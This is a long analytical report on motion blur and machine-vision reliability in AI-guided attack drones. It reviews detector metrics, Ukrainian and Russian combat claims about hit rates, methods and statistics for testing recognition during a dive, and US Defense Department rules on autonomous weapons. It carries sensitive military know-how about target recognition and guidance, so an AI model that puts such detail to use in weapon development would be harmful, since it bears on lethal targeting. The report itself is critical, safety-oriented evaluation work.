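If mAP rises, invented objects are less likely to be common, because false detections lower the score. But misidentifying a few cars as trucks would barely change it, so precision, confusion between classes and the reliability of confidence values would be more informative.

The infrared tests allow a partial check. On real blur, JFD3 raised recall from D-FINE's 0.693 to 0.730, a gain of 0.037, and raised mAP@0.5 by 0.109. Finding more targets cannot raise average precision by more than it raises recall, so at least 0.072 of the mAP gain, or about two-thirds, must have come from fewer false detections or from giving them lower confidence than correct ones. This is encouraging, but the test had only one class of target, so it could not show whether JFD3 makes one type of target look like another.

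In the landing tests, deblurring improved precision as well as recall, so it did not simply make the detector report more objects. But the tests scored only pictures that contain a marker, so they did not measure how often the software would make a similar shape look like a marker in a picture without one.

Hu and colleagues report that RT-DETR had the best balance of precision and recall on images deblurred by their diffusion model. At the same recall, it made fewer false detections on these images than on images deblurred by the other methods. They do not report how often deblurring changed the class the detector assigned to an object, or how confident the detector was when it was wrong.

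An average over all classes can mislead, as the results for trucks show. On blurred images from UAVDT, *DREB-Net* had the highest mAP@0.5 of any detector, 0.276, but its average precision for trucks was only 0.038. Its reported recall for trucks was 0.372. The recall figures seem to follow a stricter definition than recall at the 0.5 threshold, because for cars they are lower than the average precision, which would otherwise be impossible. If the network found at least 37% of the trucks, its precision over that range averaged only about 0.1, meaning that roughly nine out of ten of its truck detections were wrong.

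The false detections may have included cars and buses, poorly placed boxes or background. Restoration may not be the cause, since the other detectors also scored between 0.005 and 0.104 on trucks, and the effect of blur cannot be separated without scores on sharp images. Still, a system chosen for its mAP could be very unreliable on the class that matters to its user.

The same work plots correct detections against false ones as the confidence threshold changes. The area under this curve was 0.60 for cars, the best class, and a perfect score would be 1. Missed objects can also lower the area, so it does not show whether detections with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. Checking this requires grouping detections by confidence and counting how many in each group are correct.

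The experiment suggested earlier, with blurred pictures of similar vehicle types, could also reveal invented detail if researchers added restored versions of the pictures and a blur-trained detector for comparison. They could measure the harm directly by counting vehicles classified correctly in the sharp picture but wrongly after restoration. Comparing the confidence scores of those errors with those of correct detections would show whether a threshold could catch the errors. The set would also need empty scenes and scenes with people, so that researchers could count invented vehicles and people erased by restoration.

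## What combat reports show about machine vision in the final approach

Russia and Ukraine both use machine vision to steer some drones through the terminal phase, the seconds from the start of the final approach to impact or abort. Their war is the main public source of evidence on how this software performs outside tests. Most of this evidence is interviews, official statements, makers' claims and released videos, and it rarely includes the number of attempts.

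The fullest account is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. She interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Bondar reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. She estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

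The technology has since spread, but it's unclear how far. *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (C. J. Chivers, The New York Times, 2025) reports that one company, NORDA Dynamics, had supplied front-line units with more than 50,000 guidance modules by the end of 2025, but that drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said in September 2026, in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, that its units use more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems for strikes.

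### Following a target and recognizing one

Many systems in use are lock-on trackers, which follow whatever the pilot selects. With VGI-9, which drone makers told CSIS is one of the most widely used, the pilot finds the target, confirms it by eye and locks on, and the drone flies the rest of the way. If the radio link holds, the pilot can still make small corrections. Vladyslav Plaksin, a co-owner of the drone maker PG Robotics, told the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал that his company's attack drone doesn't choose its target either.

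Other systems recognize objects. The Ukrainian company ZIR makes a module that detects and classifies infantry, trucks, artillery and tanks. The CSIS study also lists civilian cars and minivans among the module's "target types", but doesn't explain whether the software uses those classes to rule vehicles out. In January 2026, the Slovenian newspaper Delo noted that strike videos increasingly showed colored boxes around people and vehicles, some with a class label and the option to "engage". In that arrangement, the software proposes targets, a person picks one, and the drone steers itself to it.

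The main danger from motion is a jump between frames for a lock-on tracker and blur for recognition software. At 500 meters, a vehicle 4 meters across is only 5 pixels wide in the example camera's image, and two vehicles 10 meters apart are about 13 pixels apart. The 37-pixel jump between frames in the earlier example of a fast turn could easily make a tracker without motion compensation settle on the wrong vehicle. A system that combines both functions can mislabel the target before the pilot approves it and lose the lock afterward.

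Few reports describe weapons that choose targets without approval. In Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard says that autonomy is limited to single tasks, such as tracking and terminal guidance. One possible exception is a Russian drone described in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). It reportedly detects, classifies and selects targets and doesn't need an operator to authorize the strike. The institute says that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in test groups, but it gives no figures for how often they chose correctly.

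### Reported hit rates

The best-known figures come from the CSIS study, where Bondar writes that autonomous guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organizations and companies agreed with these numbers, but the study gives no count of flights. Success is also loosely defined. Operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius" within which the drone will probably hit a tank or trench, though not necessarily its weakest point.

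A second figure comes from a sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In it, the developer claims a direct-hit rate of over 70% (DroneXL, 2026). The Ukrainian defense ministry reports a tenfold rise in successful AI-guided strikes between the start of 2026 and September, but does not give a hit rate.

| Claim | Who supplied it | Attempts | Meaning of success |
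|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15% for most cheap FPV missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | Front-line operators, to CSIS | Not given | Not defined |
| 10–20% without autonomous guidance, 70–80% with it | Military and company interviewees, to CSIS | Not given | Impact within a "reasonable" radius |
| Over 70% for the Bumblebee | The maker, reported by DroneXL | Unclear | "Direct hit" |
| Ten times as many successful strikes | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine | Not given | Not defined |

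The two rates in the CSIS comparison may count different things. The study describes the low rates for manual FPV flight as mission success, but it calls the 70–80% a rate of "target engagement". If the first counts every drone launched and the second counts only those that got close enough to lock on, the comparison overstates the software's advantage. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones, loses 40 on the way, and hits targets with 45 of the other 60. Its success rate is 75% of engagements but 45% of launches.

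The size of the improvement also depends on the pilot. CSIS summarizes the gain as three to four times the previous hit rate, but a rise from 10–20% to 70–80% could be anywhere from 3.5 to 8 times. Compared with the 30–50% that highly skilled pilots achieve, the gain would be roughly 1.4 to 2.7 times. The study also reports that units often need one or two guided drones per target instead of eight or nine. These counts may not be separate evidence, since they can be calculated from the hit rates. A 12% chance of success, for example, means about eight attempts per hit on average.

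The tenfold rise the ministry reported is weak evidence about accuracy, because it could have come from units flying far more guided drones. For example, if hits rose from 100 to 1,000 while attempts rose from 200 to 4,000, the hit rate would have fallen from 50% to 25%.

Repetition in the news has made the CSIS figures look better established than they are. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cited the 70–80% figure again in April 2026, more than a year after the study came out, without any new data. Breaking Defense combined the claimed improvement with the planned purchases to project a twelvefold increase in killing power. Both articles rely on the same interviews, so they don't independently confirm the result.

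### Failures and their possible causes

The clearest public example of a lost target involves the Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked onto an armored vehicle, turned aside at the last minute and struck a pile of debris. The institute doesn't identify the cause. Camera motion can cause this kind of error, but so can dust that hides the target or a background that resembles it.

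In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine-vision drones for almost two years called the technology "raw". The drones had trouble homing in on moving targets, and FPV cameras couldn't recognize targets at 500 meters. The manufacturer said terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances, and attributed the poor results with quadcopters to the difficulty of getting them within range of a target, not to the smoother flight of winged aircraft.

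Low resolution could explain the 500-meter limit even without blur, since few detectors could classify a vehicle only 5 pixels wide. Other makers claim longer ranges. CSIS reports that ZIR's module detects and locks onto targets from 1 kilometer, and Plaksin claims lock-on from the same distance, or from 1,500 meters in good weather. These systems may use sharper cameras or lenses with a narrower field of view, though a narrower view also magnifies blur from rotation. Locking onto a visible shape is also easier than classifying it, so these longer ranges don't necessarily contradict the 500-meter limit.

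Plaksin comes closest to blaming image quality. He says the whole concept is at risk if the operator can't lock on properly or doesn't trust the image before handing over control. But he is talking about the optics, the stability of the video transmission and the radio link together. The CSIS study mentions sensor malfunctions in harsh weather and difficulty tracking fast or camouflaged targets. None of these accounts attributes a miss to vibration or motion blur.

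The absence of blur from these reports is weak evidence that it is harmless. The drone destroys its camera and computer when it strikes, and if the link has already failed, the last frames never reach the operator. The flights in which onboard vision matters most therefore leave less evidence than other flights of what the camera recorded. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) lists optical stabilization among the products on the Ukrainian state's marketplace for defense technology. Makers clearly consider steady pictures worth selling, but the listing doesn't show how many attacks fail without stabilization.

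### Why hit rates can't isolate blur

A higher hit rate with onboard guidance doesn't show that the software copes well with motion, because onboard guidance also avoids signal lag and jamming. CSIS reports that the pilot's signal can lag by two to three seconds, during which a vehicle at 40 kilometers per hour moves 22 to 33 meters. Portable Russian jammers block signals within about 200 to 300 meters of valuable equipment, a distance that a drone diving at 30 meters per second takes 7 to 10 seconds to cross. A tracker on the drone could lose many targets to blur and still do much better than a pilot whose screen goes blank.

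The misses are just as hard to interpret. Strong wind shakes the camera, but it also pushes the drone off course and often comes with rain or low cloud. Dusk adds blur or noise to the picture, but it also makes the target harder for the pilot to see. A fast vehicle forces the drone to turn harder, which blurs the picture and would make interception more difficult even if the picture were perfect. Expensive equipment is more likely to be protected by jammers, nets and camouflage.

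Pilot skill also affects the results. A good pilot can bring the drone to a favorable position before locking on, so some of the success credited to the software may be due to the pilot. The unit that flew the Bumblebee for Chivers belongs to a brigade he calls one of Ukraine's most sophisticated. If such units receive more of the guided drones, the drones' results would look better than average for reasons unrelated to the software.

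An investigator would need onboard video, motion-sensor records and radio-link status from both hits and misses to separate these causes. No armed force appears to have published such a collection.

### What released videos leave out

Armed forces and manufacturers have much more reason to publish hits than misses. NORDA's company bulletin board, for example, listed early hits on artillery, trucks, mobile radar units and a tank. Such a list shows that the system can work, but not how often it does.

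Publishing mostly successful attacks can hide a large difference in performance between units. Suppose that two units each release videos of half of their hits but only one in 50 of their misses. If 30% of the first unit's attacks succeed and 75% of the second's do, hits will make up about 91% of the first unit's published videos and about 99% of the second's.

Videos are also poor evidence of what the software did. Dagens' *A fix to manpower needs?* describes a short clip, shared on X in April 2026, of a drone striking Russian vehicles, and cites the lack of visible manual adjustments in the final descent as evidence of onboard targeting. But a skilled pilot with a clear picture can also fly smoothly, and fiber-optic drones provide that picture despite jamming because they send video through a cable. Boxes and labels on the screen are better evidence that a detector was running, but a published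 video of a strike doesn't show how often the same detector mislabeled farm vehicles on other flights.

Observers see every attempt in a demonstration, but the conditions are easier than in combat. Chivers watched a NORDA drone chase a company SUV for half an hour without losing it, but he points out that it was daylight, the SUV was slow and alone, and nothing blocked the view.

### Accuracy and supervision

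Supporters of onboard guidance compare it with what a pilot can do through a failing link. In one attack that Chivers describes, jammers had stopped two ordinary drones before a Bumblebee crew tried the same building. The pilot and navigator agreed on the target and released the drone, which lost contact during its descent but still hit the wall. It is unclear whether the strike harmed any soldiers. РБК-Україна's *Дрон сам знаходить і знищує ціль* makes a similar case for interceptors. Once the operator has selected an enemy drone, they pursue it despite bad weather, jamming or human error. A manual drone that loses its signal may crash somewhere nobody chose, so better guidance could reduce some risks to bystanders.

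The argument for machine vision is weaker when the pilot has a good link. Technicians told Chivers that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. This seems to contradict the CSIS figures, in which AI-guided drones beat even the best pilots. Both can be true if the technicians meant hitting an exact point over a working link, while the CSIS interviewees meant reaching a target at all under jamming. A comparison with fiber-optic drones would help, because jamming would no longer give the software an advantage, but no such comparison appears to be public.

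Critics worry more about who is in control when an error occurs. The ministry says a human still decides to strike, but with lock-on tracking that decision comes before the final approach, and manufacturers are extending the distance at which the modules can take over. NORDA's early modules could do so 400 meters from the target, and by summer 2025 the range had reached 2,000 meters. At 30 meters per second, the time between approval and impact would grow from about 13 seconds to more than a minute. The pilot also approves the target when it is smallest in the picture, and the link may be gone by the time the camera is close enough to reveal a mistake.

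A person can intervene while the link works. NORDA's test pilot twice took back control just before the drone reached the SUV. In the same demonstration, when he turned the drone around, the cursor briefly marked the van he was sitting in as a possible target. After the link fails, nobody can correct a mistaken choice of target or tracking that slips to another vehicle.

Supervision is weaker still if the drone searches for a target after losing contact. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert describes an operator guiding the weapon to an area, where it finds and identifies the target by itself. The operator has approved a place and a type of target, so a misclassification caused by blur could determine what the drone hits. The expert warns that an error could endanger friendly troops or civilians, and expects operators to remain necessary. Peter Asaro of the Stop Killer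 Robots campaign went further, telling Chivers that autonomous target selection is a moral line that weapons should not cross.

The published hit rates can't settle this dispute because none of them separates strikes on anything other than the approved target. A drone that falls in an empty field and one that hits a civilian car would both count as misses. If the tracker switches to a nearby military truck, the attack may count as a success.

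## Testing recognition during a dive

Combat hit rates mix the effects of camera motion with those of jamming, weather and pilot skill. In a planned test, the evaluator chooses the target, knows what else is in view, and can record the images and the drone's movements during the dive. The evaluator can then count errors that cannot be identified from a hit rate alone, such as a strike on the wrong vehicle.

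### What a dive test has to show

An evaluator has to show that the system tracks the right object throughout the dive and rejects civilian vehicles and look-alikes. The system also has to abort, or return control to a person, when the image no longer supports the decision to strike.

Evaluators have to put similar vehicles close to the target to test whether a tracker keeps the right object. They need separate approaches with no valid target present to test whether recognition software rejects civilian objects. If every test dive has a military truck in view, software that accepts anything shaped like a truck could pass.

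A lock-on tracker can't reject a civilian vehicle because it doesn't identify what it follows, so the evaluator has to test the operator as well. The evaluator should show operators the image from the drone's own camera at the moment of lock-on, including its blur, and count how often they approve a civilian vehicle. At 500 meters, where a vehicle is only 5 pixels wide in the example camera's image, a skilled operator may do little better than guess.

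The main American policy on such weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a weapon to complete an attack within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. The directive sets no threshold for image quality below which this rule applies, so evaluators need their own criteria, written down before the first dive.

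One criterion could be that blur exceeds a set share of the target's width. A limit in pixels would make little sense, because the same smear covers a larger share of a more distant vehicle. Other criteria could be that the target has left the frame, that two objects match it about equally well, or that a person has appeared beside it.

The detector's confidence value isn't enough, because a detector can be confident and wrong, and it gives no confidence value for a person it misses. At least one criterion should therefore not depend on the detector's output, such as blur calculated from the camera's rotation and exposure time.

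An abort must also come early enough for the aircraft to avoid the object ahead, so evaluators have to measure the last point at which each aircraft can still do so. If that point is 20 meters from the target, a drone diving at 30 meters per second reaches it two-thirds of a second before impact. An abort after that point is a failure, even if the software correctly detected that the image was too poor.

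Returning control to a person takes longer. CSIS reports a signal lag of two to three seconds from Ukraine, and at that speed the drone flies 60 to 90 meters in that time. If the image fails at 50 meters, the operator can't respond in time, and only an automatic abort can stop the attack. A test that counts every handover as safe would wrongly include such cases.

Evaluators must also count needless aborts. A system that always aborts would never strike a civilian vehicle, but it would be useless. Operators who see many needless aborts may also switch the safeguard off.

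### Five ways to test

No single method reproduces the whole dive safely, repeatedly and at low cost.

| Method | Motion effects it reproduces | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded dives | Real blur, skew, shaking and changes of view | The effect of recognition errors on the flight path |
| Simulation | Changes of view and the effect of errors on the path; blur and skew only if the program models them | Any vibration, noise or blur that the model leaves out |
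| Camera and computer on a motion table | Real blur and skew from rotation and vibration | The approach to the target, wind and real scenery |
| Captive flight with an inert aircraft | Real blur, vibration and changes of view until the aircraft breaks off | The end of the dive and, usually, the effect of errors on the path |
| Live trial | All the motion effects in that dive, up to impact | Rare conditions, exact repeats and real people near the target |

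In a replay, evaluators feed recorded video to the recognition software. The frames contain blur and noise from a real camera. Every version of the software receives the same frames, so evaluators can compare versions dive by dive.

The weakness of a replay is that the camera's path is fixed. If the tracker switched to a neighboring vehicle two seconds before impact in a real flight, the drone would turn toward that vehicle, which would blur the next frames and move the right vehicle toward the edge of the view. In a replay, the right vehicle is still in the middle of the next frame, so the tracker may pick it up again. An error that would have ended in a strike on the wrong vehicle then looks like a brief slip. For the same reason, a replay can show when the software would have ordered an abort, but not whether the aircraft would have turned away in time.

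Replays can also hide the limits of the onboard computer, because a desktop machine may process every frame while the drone's computer skips some or runs a smaller version of the model. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, requires evaluators to consider how compressing or converting a model for another platform might affect it.

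A useful replay needs recordings of real dives with the objects labeled, and the collections described earlier offer little to start from. DynUAV contains no dives, and the fast descents in the landing tests by Truong and colleagues lead to a known marker, not to vehicles that a detector has to tell apart.

A simulator draws each new view from wherever the simulated drone has gone, so a recognition error changes the drone's path and the next image, as it would in flight. Evaluators can run thousands of dives, place simulated people beside the target without endangering anyone, and know exactly where every object is. The manual requires test plans to include simulation for rare and dangerous conditions.

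But an ordinary rendered frame shows a single instant, without blur or skew. To add both, the program has to render the scene at many moments within each frame. If the example camera has a readout time of 20 milliseconds and an exposure of 1/100 of a second, rendering a separate moment for each row takes 1,080 pictures per frame. At 30 frames per second, a five-second dive would need 162,000. Fewer would do in most cases, because even when the camera turns at 100° per second, the image moves only 0.03 pixels from one of these moments to the next.

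The simulated vibration also has to resemble the real aircraft's. Ji and colleagues found that software trained on synthetic rolling-shutter distortion worked poorly on real pictures, and a simulated dive could similarly mislead evaluators. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to validate simulations, including how faithfully they represent the system's performance and environment.

A motion table is a motorized platform that turns and shakes the equipment bolted to it. With the real camera and computer on the table, evaluators get real exposure times, real rolling-shutter distortion and the real processing delay. They can repeat the same shaking at noon brightness and at dusk brightness, which no flight allows. The table must be able to rotate the camera, because tilting blurs a distant target far more than straight-line shaking does.

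The camera on the table usually looks at a screen, and this limits what the test can show. A screen that refreshes 60 times a second changes its picture every 17 milliseconds. During an exposure of 1/100 of a second, the picture may not change at all, so any motion shown on the screen leaves little or no blur. Only the table's own movement blurs the image realistically. An ordinary screen is also no use for testing a thermal camera, because it doesn't reproduce the heat pattern of the scene.

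In a captive flight, a drone without explosives flies toward the target with the recognition software running, and a pilot breaks off the approach before impact. The software records which object it would have followed but usually doesn't steer. The test includes real wind, rotor vibration and light, and the aircraft can fly again within minutes.

However, the pilot has to pull away before the camera captures the most difficult images. If the drone breaks off 30 meters from the target at 30 meters per second, the footage lacks the last second of the dive, when a vehicle 4 meters across would have grown from 85 pixels wide until it filled the frame.

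Some programs use a stand-in aircraft for such flights. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists these "surrogate platforms" among its methods. A surrogate lets programs test software early, but the camera shakes with the surrogate rather than with the munition. A larger, steadier aircraft would make the software look more reliable than it is on a light munition.

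Only live trials, in which the system flies an inert aircraft all the way to impact, show how errors, flight path and images affect one another until the end. But they are expensive and hard to repeat, since gusts and light change between dives. People can't stand near the target, and dummies don't reproduce someone walking into view. The impact can also destroy the recorder and the last frames with it, unless the drone transmits them or stores them in protected memory.

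Evaluators can use live trials to check the cheaper methods. After a live dive, they can enter its path, exposure times and measured vibration into the simulator and compare the software's output frame by frame. If the real drone lost the target and the simulated one didn't, the simulator's results for similar dives aren't credible. A captive flight can serve the same purpose for the earlier part of the approach.

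### What to measure in each frame and each dive

A record of hits and misses can't show whether motion caused an error. For every frame, the evaluator needs the exposure time, the camera's angular rate, the range, the target's size in pixels and the blur length. With these figures, they can check whether errors cluster in frames where the blur is long compared with the target.

The camera must log the exposure time of each frame, because automatic exposure can lengthen it as clouds pass. The angular rate should come from a gyroscope fixed to the camera, because a soft mount or gimbal makes the camera move differently from the airframe. The gyroscope's readings must also match the frames in time. If the drone shakes 50 times a second and the gyroscope and camera clocks differ by 10 milliseconds, the record is half a cycle off and shows the camera turning left when it was turning right.

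The blur length follows from the rotation formula, with additions for the drone's forward and sideways movement. A few small lamps in the scene would allow a direct check, since each lamp leaves a streak in the shape of the blur kernel. The lamps should be far enough from the target that they don't help the software find it.

Evaluators also need to know which object is where in each frame. Hand-drawn boxes are unreliable when objects are smeared. On a test range, evaluators can instead survey the position of every parked vehicle and use the camera's position and angle to calculate where each one should appear.

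Frame records alone don't show whether a dive was safe. One misnamed frame out of 150 may be harmless if the next frame corrects it, but a single swap can decide what the drone hits. Evaluators therefore also need to record outcomes for each dive, using definitions set in advance. The following definitions would cover the main errors.

| Outcome | When it counts |
|---|---|
| Miss | The software fails to find the target, or a person whose presence should stop the attack, while there is still time to act |
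| Misnaming | It gives an object the wrong class at a moment when the system or operator could act on that class |
| Object swap | It moves to another object and is still following it at the last point for an abort |
| Late abort | It orders an abort, or returns control, too late to prevent the impact |
| Needless abort | It stops an attack although the image met all the criteria |

If blur causes a swap during a dive and the abort then comes too late, evaluators should record both failures, because fixing one wouldn't fix the other.

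#### Averages that hide the last second

A five-second approach at 30 frames per second contains 150 frames. Suppose one system takes a second to find the target and then holds it until impact, while another holds the target for four seconds and then switches to the car beside it. Both are right in 80% of frames, but only the second system strikes the wrong vehicle.

Averaging over many dives makes these errors even harder to see. If the software switches to the wrong object in the last second of 12 out of 60 dives and is otherwise correct, it is right in 8,640 of 9,000 frames, or 96%, even though a fifth of the dives ended on the wrong object.

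There are good reasons to expect trouble in that second. Blur from rotation covers a smaller share of the vehicle than it did further out, but the view changes faster. If the vehicle moves a meter sideways, its image shifts by 21 pixels at a range of 30 meters and by 128 pixels at 5 meters. The detector may also see only a door and a wheel, although its training pictures showed whole vehicles.

Evaluators should therefore report results by time before impact, with the last second separate. They should also mark the last point for an abort, because a tracking failure after the drone can no longer change where it strikes does no further harm. An error just before that point is the most serious, since it leaves the operator and the software almost no time to correct it.

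### How many dives are enough?

Sixty dives of five seconds each produce 9,000 frames but at most 60 independent trials, because the frames of one dive show the same vehicle in the same light from almost the same direction. If the software mistakes a tractor for a military vehicle in one frame, it will probably repeat the mistake in the next. Each dive also produces only one result for whether the drone ends up at the right object.

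If the true failure rate is *p* and the dives are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* dives is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance has dropped to 5%. At any higher rate, a clean run would be less likely still:

*upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

For 60 dives without a failure, the bound is 4.9%, so the system could still fail about once in every 20 dives. The common shortcut 3 ÷ *n* gives 5%. Evaluators who wrongly counted all 9,000 frames as independent trials would report a bound of 0.03%, about 150 times too low.

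The next table gives the bound for larger tests and shows how much a single failure raises it.

| Independent dives | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

Even a 1% rate of target swaps may be too high. At that rate, 100 of every 10,000 drones launched would attack the wrong object.

The number of useful trials is often smaller than the number of dives. A tracker can switch to the wrong vehicle only if another vehicle is present. If only 15 of the 60 dives had a similar vehicle near the target, a test with no switches leaves an upper bound of 18% on the switch rate in such scenes. If evaluators flew only 12 of the dives at dusk and saw no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate at dusk is 22%, regardless of the results at noon.

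Dives on the same day also tend to resemble each other, because they share the weather, the light, the aircraft and often the target. Survey statisticians estimate the effect with this formula:

*effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

Here *m* is the number of dives in each group, and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 if dives on the same day are no more alike than any others and 1 if the day alone decides the result. With 60 dives spread over six days and a *ρ* of 0.2, the effective number is about 21, and a clean record leaves an upper bound of roughly 13%. Evaluators can reduce this problem by changing the target, the aircraft and the time of day between dives.

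A test that allows no failures will also reject many good systems. A system that fails on average once in 500 dives has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 300. Its developer would be tempted to make a small change and start again, counting only the new dives. Repeated attempts make a pass less meaningful. A system that fails in 5% of its dives has less than a 5% chance of passing a 60-dive test that allows no failures, but about a 21% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Evaluators should publish every attempt, including those with earlier versions.

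Simulation can supply the missing numbers, but real dives are still needed to check them. A hundred thousand simulated dives would give a very precise failure rate for the simulator, yet that rate would be wrong for the aircraft if the simulated camera shook too little.

### What official rules require

The American rules require realistic testing, but neither the directive nor the manual names platform motion, vibration or blur.

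The testing section of the Department of Defense directive applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the armed forces buy them. It requires "realistic" developmental and operational tests, which check the system while engineers are still building it and under the conditions of its intended use. The directive's definition of failure includes an open-ended list of possible causes, such as jamming, decoys, coding errors and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A careful tester would surely count a drone's own shaking as part of a realistic environment, but another could fly smooth approaches on a calm day and still claim to have followed the text.

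The directive also leaves open how much proof is required. Testing must "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons work as intended. The 2012 version used the word "ensure", and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, calls the new wording a softer requirement in his annotated comparison of the two versions (Scharre, 2023). The directive assigns a senior official to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but contains no figures, so testers can't tell from it whether 60 clean dives would be enough or whether they would need 300.

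How much outside scrutiny a system gets depends on who selects the target. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the individual target and the software only guides the weapon to it, as in lock-on tracking. A purely semi-autonomous weapon needs testing and a legal review, but not the additional approval by senior officials that most autonomous weapons need before development and again before fielding. An operator who approves only a type of target, such as one model of tank, hasn't selected a specific target under the directive's definitions.

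Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Evaluators should test everything the software can do, since an armed force can change its doctrine without changing the weapon.

In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior approvals. The waiver clause doesn't extend to the section on testing.

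The 2023 text of the directive may no longer be in force. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September, but news coverage since then doesn't appear to mention a new version. Congress has also considered new rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate draft would regulate autonomous weapons, while a less detailed House version would require the Pentagon to update the directive. The Senate draft's prospects were uncertain at the time.

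The Department of Defense manual comes closer to requiring a dive test. Testers must define the full range of conditions in which a system will operate and collect evidence across that range. They must also keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see and that includes examples unlike the training data. The manual also suggests measuring how closely the test data match the real operating environment. Footage from a hovering camera drone would be a poor match for a diving drone if the comparison included motion.

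The manual's procedures don't yet apply to generative AI. This exclusion seems to cover diffusion models that deblur frames before detection, even though they can insert details that the camera never recorded.

The guidebook's advice is not binding. It warns that "black box" software has unknown performance in untested scenarios, and it covers simulation, surrogate platforms and "runtime assurance", which generally means monitoring a system while it operates so that it can fall back on a safer action. It does not cover the automation of tasks for human-operated systems. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers an FPV drone with lock-on tracking, since a pilot flies it until the final approach.

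#### Tests after a change

Both the directive and the manual require monitoring for changes in a system or its environment that call for more testing. On a small drone, mechanical changes such as a worn propeller, a lighter camera or a stiffer mount can alter the blur even when the software stays the same, so a rule that requires new tests only after a software update would not cover them.

Monitoring doesn't always seem to be in place. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample is small,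 some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons, so the survey provides little evidence about small drones in particular.

There is also pressure to shorten reviews. A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026 bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change creates new risk", according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo covers weapons against drones, not loitering munitions. If the Pentagon adopted the same rule for attack drones, evaluators would have to show that a new propeller or camera mount can be a material change, most obviously by measuring blur before and after the change.

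#### Legal reviews

The Department of Defense directive requires lawyers to check that each weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, in particular the law of war. Many other countries have a similar duty under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified. They must determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, but the article doesn't prescribe a test method.

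A legal review depends on the technical evidence behind it. The law of war prohibits attacks with weapons that can't be directed at a specific military objective. A lawyer who sees a high recognition score from steady footage could conclude that a drone meets this standard, without knowing that it confuses vehicles during a hard turn. Evaluators should give reviewers the results for each kind of error, the upper bounds, the conditions of the test dives and any conditions they didn't test.

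Britain is bound by Article 36 and has its own rules for military AI in the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936. The American documents therefore don't show what British testers have to do.

Outsiders can rarely check how an armed force has applied such rules to a particular drone. When DefenseScoop asked about specific weapons for *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the directive's review process for any particular system.
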